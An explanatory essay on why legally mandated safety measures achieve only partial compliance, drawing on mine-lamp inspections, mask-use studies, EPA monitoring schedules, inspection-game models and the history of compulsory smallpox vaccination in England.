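# Why mandated safety measures achieve partial compliance: certification, inspection and individual evasion

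## Rules, certificates and inspections: what each one checks

A mandated safety measure is a precaution that the law requires, such as a vaccination, a lock on a miner's lamp or a yearly test of a car's exhaust. Governments usually back the mandate with certificates and inspections. A certificate states that somebody met a requirement at a given time, and others then rely on it without checking again. Inspectors look at the equipment or the work and can penalise violations. Many mandates still settle into partial compliance, a lasting state in which some of the people bound by the rule carry out the measure and others do not.

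In nineteenth-century Britain, miners in gassy coal pits used safety lamps, which enclosed the flame and were locked to stop the men opening them underground. After an explosion in the early 1880s, the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, answered questions in Parliament. According to the official record, Hansard's *Mines Regulation Act 1872*, the manager had held a certificate of competency since 1875, and someone had examined the mine and reported it safe before the men went to work. Two men who went down immediately after the explosion said they found two safety lamps unscrewed. Harcourt repeated their account with the qualification "if correct". If it was correct, someone had opened a lamp even though the manager was certified and the mine had been inspected.

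### Four meanings of compliance

The word "compliance" can refer to at least four different facts about a pit like that one:

1. Adoption: the owner has accepted the rule and written it into the pit's own regulations.
2. Equipment: the pit has lockable lamps, and someone locks them before the shift.
3. Certification: a document states that the manager is competent, or that the lamps were locked and the mine safe that morning.
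4. Practice: each miner keeps his lamp shut, every time, until he is back at the surface.

Adopting a rule, certifying a workplace and carrying out the measure happen at different times and in front of different people, so the first two can be done without the third. An owner adopts a rule once. A certifier visits on one day, and the certificate may then last a year. Workers must carry out the measure thousands of times in that year, mostly with no outsider watching. If the one visit goes well, the register shows full compliance, even if workers skipped the measure on every other day. At Abram Colliery near Wigan, the site of an explosion in 1881, staff checked that the men's lamps were locked before work and had never found an unlocked one, according to the Northern Mine Research Society's *Abram Colliery Explosion*. Whatever caused the explosion, those checks did not establish whether the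 lamps stayed locked during the shift.

Practice can fall far short of a rule. Kenya made face masks compulsory in public in April 2020 and set harsh fines. That August and September, Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues sent observers to 71 villages and 10 weekly markets in one part of the country for *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (2021). Of the 9,533 people observed, 4.7 percent wore a mask over their mouth and nose, and another 5.7 percent had a visible mask but were not wearing it properly.

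### Who fails, and why

A safety mandate involves three parties, and any of them can fail. The organisation bound by the rule may never adopt the measure, or may adopt it and later let it lapse. The individual who has to carry it out, such as a miner, nurse or driver, may skip it even though the organisation has bought the equipment and written the instructions. The certifier or inspector may sign off without checking, or may inspect on a date that everyone knew in advance.

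The party being judged can also be the one that collects the evidence. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties have to meet national limits on air pollution, and state and local agencies take the readings that decide whether they do. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments skip readings when they expect bad air. They inferred when governments expected it from the governments' own public alerts, which are based on local pollution forecasts.

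People fail to comply for at least five reasons. The most obvious is expense or inconvenience, since the measure takes money or time and often brings little benefit to the person who has to provide it. Some people do not believe in the danger and will skip even a cheap precaution. Others object on principle, and may accept that the danger is real but still reject the measure, or reject compulsion as such. Some cannot comply because they lack equipment, time or training. Others decide that the rule does not apply to the particular case, which may be an honest judgement or a convenient one. People who object on principle often refuse openly, while those with other motives have more reason to evade, meaning to avoid the measure while appearing to comply or escaping notice.

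The five reasons for noncompliance call for different remedies. A fine, the main tool in economic models of inspection, can outweigh an inconvenience, but it does not help someone without a mask get one. The reasons are hard to tell apart by observation alone, but researchers can sometimes separate them by changing one condition and measuring the effect. Uganda handed out free masks in a national campaign, and *Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda* tracked the effect in Mbale district. Correct use in public rose from 0.5 percent of the people observed to 1.1 percent, so inability to get a mask was not the main obstacle there.

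Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In Kenya, 15.2 percent of people on public transport wore a mask correctly, against 2.1 percent in villages. Jakubowski and colleagues take this as a sign that people wear masks where the risk is higher, which would mean that disbelief in the danger explains much of the low compliance elsewhere. But a passenger may also be more likely to meet a policeman, or a driver who insists on masks, than someone walking alone through a village, and enforcement would then explain the same difference.

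### Decoupling

An organisation's practice can also differ from its rules without anyone in it setting out to cheat. Meyer and Rowan (1977) give the classic sociological account in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They asked why modern organisations keep adding departments, programmes and procedures when research on daily work keeps finding that people ignore many of them. They argued that organisations adopt such structures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them. A company with a safety programme looks responsible and is better placed against a charge of negligence, whether or not the programme prevents accidents. Looking responsible brings support and resources, which help the organisation survive.

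These structures conflict with the work. Because rules are general, a standard treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses and thought each had drawbacks. An organisation that rejects the rule loses support. One that follows it rigidly has to cut itself off from outsiders, who may soon lose faith in it. Admitting that the official structure does not fit the work undermines that structure, and so does promising reform, because it means admitting that the present arrangement is wrong.

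On this account, organisations instead decouple, keeping the formal policy intact while letting daily practice diverge from it. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not look closely at it. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Inspection becomes a ceremony, because a real inspection would make the inconsistencies public. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments cooperate by tending to take credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan thought this was a more stable arrangement for these outsiders than relying on inspection and control.

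Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether society is better or worse off for decoupling. Their argument was theoretical, illustrated mainly with schools and hospitals, and they offered it as hypotheses to test. They expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find results hard to judge. Safety measures probably belong in that group, since it is hard to observe the accidents a precaution has prevented.

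A study of hospital accreditation partly tests the idea. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, followed 27 measures month by month for four years at a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi, which an international accreditor surveyed in December 2009. In the year before the survey, 74 percent of the measures rose significantly. Afterwards, the trend worsened significantly in 48 percent of them and improved significantly in 4 percent. This pattern suggests that the hospital prepared for the survey and then relaxed. Yet three years later performance stood at about 90 percent, some 20 points above where it had begun, which a purely ceremonial exercise should not achieve. However, the study covers one hospital with no comparison group, and many of its measures count completed paperwork, such as consent and pain assessment forms, which does not establish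 what staff did in practice.

### Why compliance figures mislead

Most compliance figures come from certificates, inspections that people expect, or reports by the people being assessed. All three sources tend to overstate compliance.

Self-reports are the easiest to test. Between mid-June and early September 2020, Jakubowski and colleagues also interviewed 1,960 residents of the same area by telephone about 6,225 outings. For 76 percent of those outings, respondents said they always wore a mask. The interviews and the observations covered different people (almost 70 percent of the respondents were women, against about 40 percent of those observed), but the gap between reported and observed mask use persisted within each sex, age group and type of place. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* reports a similar gap in Bangladesh. More than 80 percent of respondents to a telephone survey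 in April 2020 said they wore masks, but observers found 51 percent of people wearing them in late May, around the time the government made masks compulsory, and 26 percent at the same 1,441 places in June. The government threatened fines but did little or nothing to enforce the rule.

Inspections understate violations when people have even a little time to prepare. Health inspectors in Las Vegas arrive unannounced, but when a casino or shopping mall houses several restaurants, staff at the others can guess what is coming once the inspector is in the first kitchen. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later in a visit. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21 percent more demerits and cited it for 31 percent more critical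 violations, the class most directly tied to foodborne illness. The difference was concentrated in faults that staff can fix quickly. If a kitchen can fix a fault before the inspector gets there, inability to comply does not explain why the fault was there.

A published timetable does similar damage. Many American monitors for particle pollution have run only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts on its website a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days as well, and found that it was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Zou found no such cycle around monitors that ran every day, and the cycle around the others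 disappeared when the monitor was retired. These comparisons make it hard to think of an innocent explanation for the six-day cycle.

The EPA's own Office of Inspector General later reached a more cautious version of the same conclusion. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimated that, at sites that monitor one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on the days without monitoring. At sites meant to monitor every day, it was about 4 percent higher when the monitors were offline. A timetable cannot explain that second gap, which fits better with agencies switching monitors off on bad days, though equipment failing in heavy smoke could have the same effect. The inspectors did not allege malicious behaviour at any particular site, but they calculated that 18 percent of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days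 would go from meeting the standard to failing it if the gap were counted.

Even unannounced inspections may not show how staff normally work. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has made unannounced visits since 2006. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, found that fewer patients died in the weeks when its surveyors were visiting. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93 percent in those weeks and 6.41 percent in other weeks. Staff apparently work differently when they know they are being watched, even if they had no warning.

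By contrast, a Danish experiment found that unannounced visits were no better at detecting problems, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. The experiment, reported in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced visits. Australia later made short-notice visits compulsory anyway. With so few hospitals, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The surveyors may also have been checking things that a hospital cannot fix in a few weeks, in which case notice would not help it much.

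### Better measures

A good measure of practice is one that people cannot foresee and whose result they cannot influence. Covert observation comes closest. For the mask counts, observers stood at a distance and did not ask permission, an approach two ethics boards had approved. This method works better in public places than inside factories. Independent instruments can cover sites that observers cannot easily watch. Zou's satellite data were crude, with one pass a day at about half past ten in the morning and readings averaged over squares ten kilometres wide, but no county could influence them. The Inspector General recommended regular screening of this kind and restricted access to the monitoring timetable, and the EPA agreed to both.

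Researchers who can't observe compliance can ask about it indirectly with a list experiment. Respondents hear several statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. A random half also hear a sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people for whom it is true. Grépin, Mueller and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Unmasking the truth* to study mask rules in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, and found large gaps between the compliance people claimed when asked directly and the compliance the lists implied. The method yields only a group average, so it cannot identify individual offenders.

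The corresponding tool for certifiers and inspectors is the back-check, a repeat measurement that tests whether the first one was truthful. Its value depends on what the second person measures. At the Abu Dhabi hospital, a second staff member re-collected a sample of the data, and the hospital accepted 90 percent agreement. If both people read the same patient file, the back-check tests whether the data were copied correctly. Someone would have had to be at the bedside to learn whether a nurse carried out the assessment described in the file.

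## Why some people comply and others do not: models of inspection

Economists usually explain noncompliance with a model from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it also fits a person deciding whether to comply with a safety measure.

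Suppose the measure costs someone an amount c, counting money, time and annoyance. Inspectors visit with probability p, a visit reveals the breach with probability d, and the penalty is F. A person who weighs only these amounts, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, skips the measure when

c > p × d × F

In this model, people comply when the measure costs them less than the expected penalty for skipping it. With a 10 percent chance of inspection, a 50 percent chance of detection and a fine of 2,000, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.50 × 2,000 = 100. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 200 across the population, half the people find it cheaper to comply and the other half skip the measure. So partial compliance can arise even if everyone is equally honest and informed.

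In this model, most of the reasons for noncompliance given earlier affect c. People who doubt the danger see no benefit to offset the trouble of complying, so their c is higher. For someone who cannot get the equipment, c is effectively unlimited.

Becker also explained why governments might choose rare inspections and heavy fines. Halving the chance of inspection to 5 percent and doubling the fine to 4,000 leaves the expected penalty unchanged and saves money on inspectors. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. He also cited estimates for seven American felonies in which offending usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Becker thought a government should stop adding enforcement once any more would cost society more than the offences it would prevent, so some partial compliance may be deliberate policy.

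### A false certificate

Suppose people can also buy a false certificate for 20 that protects them completely, even during an inspection. Anyone whose cost of compliance exceeds 20 will buy one, because 20 is less than both that cost and the expected penalty of 100. Only the one in ten people whose costs are below 20 still carry out the measure, and they get a genuine certificate, which is assumed to be free for simplicity. Everyone now holds a certificate, so compliance on paper is 100 percent, but actual compliance has fallen from 50 percent to 10 percent.

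A fine of 20,000 would make no difference here, because nobody would ever pay it. The price of evasion is now the price of the certificate. A regulator could raise that price with back-checks. If these gave each false certificate a 4 percent chance of exposure, with a fine of 2,000 for the holder, they would add 80 to its cost. Evasion would then cost 100 and half the population would comply again. Further back-checks would achieve nothing on their own, since people could do without a certificate and take their chances with the ordinary inspectors, also at an expected cost of 100. (This assumes no separate penalty for lacking one.)

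### Inspectors who respond

In Becker's inequality, the chance of inspection is fixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that police and inspectors, unlike the weather, respond to what people do. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acted as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

An inspection game is a model in which both sides choose. Suppose that everyone's cost of compliance is 100, the fine is 2,000 and every visit to an offender reveals the breach. A visit costs the inspectorate 50. An undetected breach does harm that the inspectorate values at 500, and a visit prevents that harm, so catching a breach is worth 500 to it. The four possible outcomes are:

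| | Person complies | Person skips the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Person −100, inspectorate −50 | Person −2,000, inspectorate −50 |
| Inspector stays away | Person −100, inspectorate 0 | Person 0, inspectorate −500 |

In every cell of the payoff table, one side would do better by changing its choice. If inspectors always visit, everyone complies, and the visits waste money. If inspectors then stop visiting, people start skipping the measure, and visits become worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, meaning a combination that neither side has a reason to leave, is for each side to choose at random between its two options.

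In the table, a visit costs the inspectorate 50 and brings in an average of 500 times the breach rate, so the inspectorate is indifferent between visiting and not visiting when the breach rate is 50/500, or 10 percent. A person who skips the measure saves 100 and expects to lose 2,000 times the inspection rate, so people are indifferent between complying and not complying when the inspection rate is 100/2,000, or 5 percent.

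If the fine doubles to 4,000, breaches fall at first. Inspectors then find a breach on fewer than one visit in ten, which does not cover their costs, so they cut visits until the inspection rate reaches 2.5 percent. At that rate, skipping the measure is as attractive as it was before the fine rose, and the breach rate returns to 10 percent. The heavier fine has only halved the number of inspections. Tsebelis proved this for any payoffs with the same circular pattern, and argued that it holds for regulated industries as well as for speeding drivers. Making compliance cheaper has the same effect in the model. If a subsidy halves the cost of the measure to 50, inspections fall by half and breaches stay at 10 percent.

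This also holds when people's costs differ. If costs range from 0 to 200, as in the first example, inspectors settle on a rate of 9 percent. The expected penalty is then 180, and the tenth of the population with costs above that skip the measure. Raising the fine to 4,000 lowers the inspection rate to 4.5 percent, and the same people still skip it.

Tsebelis (1990) later concluded, in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, that a government that wants fewer offences has to change the payoffs of the police. If a visit cost the inspectorate in the example 25 instead of 50, the breach rate would fall to 5 percent.

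Other scholars soon challenged the argument. In an exchange with Tsebelis, Bianco argued that the game should be a repeated one, and Ordeshook that two-person games could not capture the problem (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990). Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game*, a 2025 article, applies evolutionary game theory to the puzzle. Tsebelis acknowledged that his own evidence was indirect. It consisted mainly of a 1978 review that had found no firm proof that penalties deter.

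Whether fines matter probably depends on how freely inspectors can adjust the number of visits they make. An inspectorate with a fixed staff and a yearly quota will not make fewer visits when breaches become rarer, and it may not know that they have. Becker's model is the better guide to such an agency.

### Committing to an inspection rate

An inspectorate can also choose to give up its freedom to adjust how often it inspects. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side chooses. In the example, the inspectorate would announce that it will visit 5 percent of people, or very slightly more, whatever it finds. Since fewer breaches would no longer lead to fewer visits, nobody would gain by skipping the measure, and everyone would comply.

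The inspection rate is still 5 percent, but the breach rate has dropped from 10 percent to zero. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof. Without commitment, some breaches have to persist, because inspectors would have no reason to inspect if everyone complied. A committed inspectorate inspects anyway, and its average loss per person falls from 50 to 2.5, the cost of visiting one person in twenty. The fine also becomes useful again, since doubling it would secure full compliance with half the visits.

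Tsebelis had considered police who move first and thought the result stayed the same. But he assumed the police would reduce patrols once people stopped offending, which a binding commitment prevents.

A promise to inspect at a set rate is hard to keep. When everyone complies, the 50 spent on each visit looks wasted, and a finance ministry may well say so. Letting outsiders verify the rate helps, and von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another random device. The inspectorate publishes the odds but must keep the dates secret. The EPA published its monitoring calendar, so polluters knew which days they could pollute without being monitored.

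A fixed quota of visits creates a further problem, because people can tell when it has been used up. In von Stengel's model, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period, and the person under inspection sees each one. If the inspector commits to the right probability of visiting at each stage, that person complies while any visits remain and violates freely afterwards. Suppose there is one visit a year and the costs and fine are those of the example. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in January with a probability of 1 in 31, and should still have the visit available at the start of December in about two years out of three. Waiting helps because an unused visit continues to deter violations, while a visit in January would leave eleven months with no risk of inspection.

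Commitment works only if the inspectorate prefers compliance to catching breaches. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, warns that rewards for enforcement can backfire. The example shows one way this could happen. If inspectors earned a bonus of 10,000 for every breach they caught and could choose their own inspection rate, they would do best to visit slightly fewer than 5 percent of people. Everyone would then skip the measure, and the bonuses would outweigh the harm for which inspectors are held responsible. Tsebelis advises changing the enforcers' payoffs, and making visits cheaper is therefore a safer way to do this than offering large rewards for catching breaches.

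### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington drew attention to a pattern that neither model explains well. *Regulatory dealing*, a later article, describes how firms comply a significant part of the time even though the EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes and the firms it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying.

In Harrington's model, as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) explain, the regulator sorts firms by their past compliance into a cooperative class, which it rarely inspects, and a non-cooperative class, which faces much heavier enforcement. A firm caught in violation therefore risks a period of closer scrutiny as well as a fine.

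A made-up case shows how this helps when the law caps fines at a low level. Compliance costs a firm 100 a month, and the highest legal fine is 300. Each month, the regulator has a 10 percent chance of inspecting a trusted firm and a 50 percent chance of inspecting a distrusted one. A trusted firm caught in violation pays the fine and becomes distrusted until an inspector next finds it in compliance. The firm spends least if it violates while trusted, which lasts ten months on average, and complies while distrusted, which lasts two. It therefore complies a sixth of the time and is inspected twice in an average cycle of twelve months. If the regulator had spread those inspections evenly over all firms and months, the expected penalty would have been 50 a month, and the firm would never have complied.

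Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested one part of this scheme in the laboratory by moving participants between two such groups according to their record. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they attributed to people calculating imperfectly. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington had assumed identical firms with known compliance costs, and that the result may not hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory dealing* explains the leniency differently, as the agency tolerating some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

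Firms may also overestimate the risk of being penalised, or learn about it from their neighbours. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. They attribute much of this to the regulator's reputation, since firms that had not been fined also responded. An additional inspection had a comparatively small effect, and they detected no effect from sanctions without a fine. If fines are this visible, firms may estimate the expected penalty to be well above what a researcher calculates from the records, which would partly explain Harrington's puzzle.

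### Legitimacy and graduated enforcement

Researchers outside economics have a simpler explanation, which is that many people obey rules because they think they should. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later, about how often they broke everyday laws such as those on speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience, reported fewer offences, even after he allowed for how likely they thought punishment was. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, and less on whether they got the outcome they wanted.

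Tyler's findings rely on self-reports, and the mask studies described earlier found a large gap between reported and observed behaviour. Someone who respects the law may be more reluctant to admit breaking it, which would produce the same correlation. Still, unlike Becker's account, Tyler's implies that an inspectorate can lose compliance by treating people unfairly, even if its visits and fines stay the same.

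In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned a similar idea into a method of enforcement, which they pictured as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. They reasoned that firms have mixed motives. Punishing a well-meaning manager at the first visit may breed resentment, but a cynical manager can exploit a regulator that only ever persuades. A credible threat of severe penalties helps the regulator to resolve most cases by persuasion.

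In practice this looks much like Harrington's scheme, since both reserve harsh treatment for firms with a bad record. If compliance rose under such a system, an observer could not easily tell whether firms had responded to respect or to the threat of harsher treatment. Both approaches also need the regulator to know which firms have broken the rules. Inspectors will keep treating a firm with a convincing false certificate as cooperative, so it stays at the base of the pyramid indefinitely.

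### Random inspections in California

Researchers can rarely test inspections by experiment, because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble. Inspected workplaces can therefore look more dangerous than others even if inspections help. California's workplace safety agency, however, chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random. In a 2012 *Science* article, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

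Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the firm's chances of survival, although with 409 pairs they could have missed a modest effect.

The result suggests that inspection is more than a formality, but the simplest expected-penalty model does not easily explain it. Firms in both groups faced the same law, the same fines and, before the draw, the same chance of a visit. If a visit does not change the chance of another, a manager who found it cheaper to skip a precaution before should still find it cheaper afterwards, so the visit itself must have changed something. Inspectors may have ordered repairs or pointed out hazards that managers were glad to fix. Managers may also have raised their estimate of the risk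 of being caught, or expected a return visit of the kind Harrington described. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and it does not measure whether managers thought the inspectors were fair.

The study has other limits. The uninspected firms also knew that an inspector might come, so the estimate leaves out any effect of the threat alone. Injuries are an indirect measure of safety practice, since a workplace can skip precautions and still avoid accidents by luck. Some employers may have responded to inspection by discouraging claims, but that is a less likely explanation because minor injuries are the easiest to leave unreported, and the cost of claims fell more than their number. The study also concerns government inspectors, who did not depend on the employers for their income.

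### When the client pays the certifier

Several assumptions of the models fail when a mandate relies on private certifiers whom the client chooses and pays, as many do. In Becker's inequality, the chance of detection, d, depends on how hard a breach is to spot. A certifier paid by the client can choose d, and may keep it low by checking very little. The penalty also applies only if the certifier reports what he finds.

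The inspection game changes more drastically when the certifier depends on clients for business. Suppose an honest check costs him 50 and failing a client loses him future business worth 300, whereas the public inspectorate gained 500 from catching a breach. He loses money by checking honestly whatever the breach rate, so the balance at 10 percent disappears. He signs without checking, and clients who know this skip the measure. Vehicle test centres that take bribes and pollution auditors hired by the polluter face similar incentives.

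Competition also makes it harder for certifiers to commit to strict checks, because clients may leave for a more lenient certifier. A firm that fails with one certifier can start afresh with another if nobody passes on its record. Competition normally benefits customers, but here it lowers the price of a false certificate. A certifier who cares about his reputation with the people who rely on his certificates has some reason to refuse to issue one, but only if they can find out that it was false. They usually cannot without a back-check by someone who does not depend on the same client for payment.

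## Compulsory smallpox vaccination in England, 1853 to 1907

In eighteenth-century England, smallpox killed mainly young children. In 1798 Edward Jenner published evidence that people who had caught cowpox, a disease of dairy cows, did not catch smallpox afterwards. Doctors began inserting lymph, the matter from cowpox sores, into the arms of healthy people, a practice that became known as vaccination. From 1840 the Poor Law Guardians, the mostly elected local boards that ran relief for the poor, had to offer vaccination free. Parliament made it compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. The fullest record of how the mandate worked is the Royal Commission on Vaccination's *A Report on Vaccination and Its Results*, which the commissioners signed in 1896 after seven years of hearings.

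### A law without an enforcer

The 1853 Act required parents to have a child vaccinated within three months of birth and set a fine of up to 20 shillings, about five days' wages. But it authorised nobody to enforce this requirement, according to Indiana University Libraries' *United Kingdom*, a history of the vaccination laws. An 1858 Act allowed registrars of births and some other officials to prosecute, and an 1861 Act allowed Guardians to appoint someone to do so, but neither required anyone to act. The Royal Commission judged that the parents' duty was "little more than nominal" until paid officers took over enforcement, although it thought the law's existence alone had persuaded some parents.

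In 1859 the Medical Officer of Health for Shoreditch, the doctor who advised that London parish on public health, proposed that registrars send vaccinators a monthly list of babies over four months old without a certificate. The vaccinators would then visit their homes. The Royal Commission was still recommending home visits in 1896.

The courts then weakened the law further. In 1863 magistrates fined a parent 2s 6d for failing to have a child vaccinated. When the registrar prosecuted again over the same child, the Court of Queen's Bench ruled that this was a single offence, for which the parent had already been punished. A parent could therefore pay one small fine and leave a child unvaccinated without further penalty.

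An Act of 1867 required Guardians to prosecute. It also allowed a magistrate to order the vaccination of a particular child, fine the parent for disobeying, and repeat the order without limit. Appointing a paid vaccination officer was still optional, and 121 of the 260 unions (groups of parishes under one board) that government inspectors visited in 1870 had not done so. Parliament made the appointment compulsory in 1871. A parliamentary committee had also recommended limiting the penalties to two for each child, or one if it was the full amount, but the House of Lords removed the limit by eight votes to seven.

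### From birth to summons

In London in 1875, parents who registered a birth received a notice within a week telling them to have the child vaccinated and where to find the public vaccinator. They had three months to take the child to him, or to a private doctor at their own expense. If they went to the public vaccinator, they had to bring the child back a week later so he could check whether the vaccination had worked. He could also take lymph from the blisters on the child's arm to vaccinate other infants, and parents who prevented him risked a fine of 20 shillings.

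If the vaccination had worked, the doctor signed a certificate, the vaccination officer recorded it, and the parents kept a copy. A form from the 1860s, catalogued as *Compulsory vaccination act*, has a note on the back about keeping it as proof.

If no certificate arrived, the officer followed up and could summon the parents before a magistrate. Parents could pay a fine and still leave the child unvaccinated. Those who did not pay could have their goods seized or go to prison. The officer might prosecute once as a matter of routine, but under a government order of 1874 needed special instructions from the local board of Guardians before seeking a further order over the same child.

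Nobody could vaccinate a child against the parents' will. The Royal Commission stressed this limit and observed that "compulsory" meant only that refusal carried a financial penalty.

### Four certificates and their uses

A certificate of successful vaccination satisfied the law, so its value depended on what the doctor counted as success. The official standard was four blisters. Poor Law guardians paid public vaccinators for each success, which gave the vaccinators a reason to count doubtful cases, but government inspectors checked their work and rewarded those who did it well. Private doctors were paid by the parents and did not have to follow the standard.

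Some private doctors competed for patients by vaccinating less thoroughly. In 1887 the Medical Officer of Health for Kensington passed on a complaint about doctors who promised young mothers that they would vaccinate the baby's arm in one place instead of four. The Medical Officer of Health for Surbiton wrote in 1898 that such doctors were "a small but real minority". Public and private vaccinators did roughly equal numbers of vaccinations, yet far more of the children under ten who died of smallpox had been patients of private doctors, the reverse of what officials had expected. Private doctors had a conflict of interest because they were paid by the parents whose compliance they certified, but many of these parents probably thought their children were getting real protection.

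Other certificates were mistaken. Around 1901, vaccination officers examined children in Westminster schools and found some with no vaccination marks whose parents said they had been vaccinated. In several cases the officers checked the register and found a certificate of success. The Medical Officer of Health for Westminster said that the officers had not kept a count, and thought that careless doctors had certified a slight swelling as a success. Parents may have contributed to such errors. In 1870 the Medical Officer of Health for Whitechapel complained that many would not bring a child back to a private doctor on the eighth day, when a failed vaccination would have been visible.

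It is less certain how much protection a single mark gave. St Olave District's *Annual report of the vital statistics and sanitary condition of the District* includes the Royal Commission's conclusion that three or four insertions protected better than one or two. But a later report by the Medical Officer of Health for Westminster records that the government asked public vaccinators to try a single insertion around 1930. Some of the children with one mark were probably better protected than the critics supposed.

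A certificate of postponement stated that a child was not well enough for vaccination. It lasted two months, and a doctor could renew it until he considered the child fit. It was a complete defence against prosecution, so a sympathetic doctor could have kept a healthy child unvaccinated for years by renewing it. A certificate of insusceptibility stated that vaccination would not take in that child, but a deliberately feeble attempt with poor lymph would have looked much like insusceptibility. From 1898, parents could also get a certificate of conscientious objection, and those who merely wanted to avoid the trouble could have claimed a belief they did not hold.

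### Quiet default

Officials measured failure mainly by the proportion of children "not finally accounted for", which included postponed cases and, later, exemptions. In London it fell from 8.8 percent of births in 1872 to 5.7 percent in 1881, according to the London County Council (1902). It then rose almost every year, to 18.4 percent in 1892 and 33.0 percent in 1898.

The poor East End parish of Shoreditch did better than London as a whole. Of 4,511 children born there in 1892, 3,516 (78 percent) were successfully vaccinated, according to the Parish of St. Leonard, Shoreditch's *Annual report on the health and sanitary condition of the Parish*. Not all of the other 22 percent were defaulters, since only 10.8 percent of births were unaccounted for. Many of the remaining children had presumably died before anyone could vaccinate them. In England outside London, the unaccounted share was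 14.3 percent that year, up from 6.7 percent in 1887.

These returns do not distinguish parents who never found the time from those who thought vaccination was poison. Scottish records are more helpful because the official vaccinator there visited defaulters and recorded the reason for any refusal. The Royal Commission obtained the results for the second half of 1892, when the Scottish list contained 6,613 defaulters. Official vaccinators dealt with 1,006 of them and other doctors with 1,604. Another 1,833 had died, had moved away or could not be found, and 1,178 had postponement certificates. Officials classified 18 as insusceptible, recorded only 50 refusals and brought 22 prosecutions.

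In Scotland, far more parents neglected vaccination than refused it, and a visit was often enough to make them comply. England had a stronger opposition movement, and its defaulters may have been harder to persuade. But vaccination also required two trips to a station, which was a burden for working parents, and the Royal Commission believed that without a penalty many would neglect it even if they had no objection.

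### How Leicester stopped complying

Leicester obeyed the law at first, and in 1875 only about 4 percent of its children were unaccounted for. But smallpox had killed 346 people in the town in 1872, even though its own medical officer said that vaccination had been carefully attended to. Ross's *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889* traces the early loss of confidence to this apparent failure of vaccination.

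In Leicester, the share of children successfully vaccinated fell from 84 percent of those born in 1873 (3,730 of 4,446) to 36 percent of those born in 1883 (1,732 of 4,819). A local newspaper published the 1883 figures in August 1884, when parents could still have complied late, but it doubted that many would. By the mid-1890s, the Royal Commission put the unvaccinated share of the town's newborns at 80 percent.

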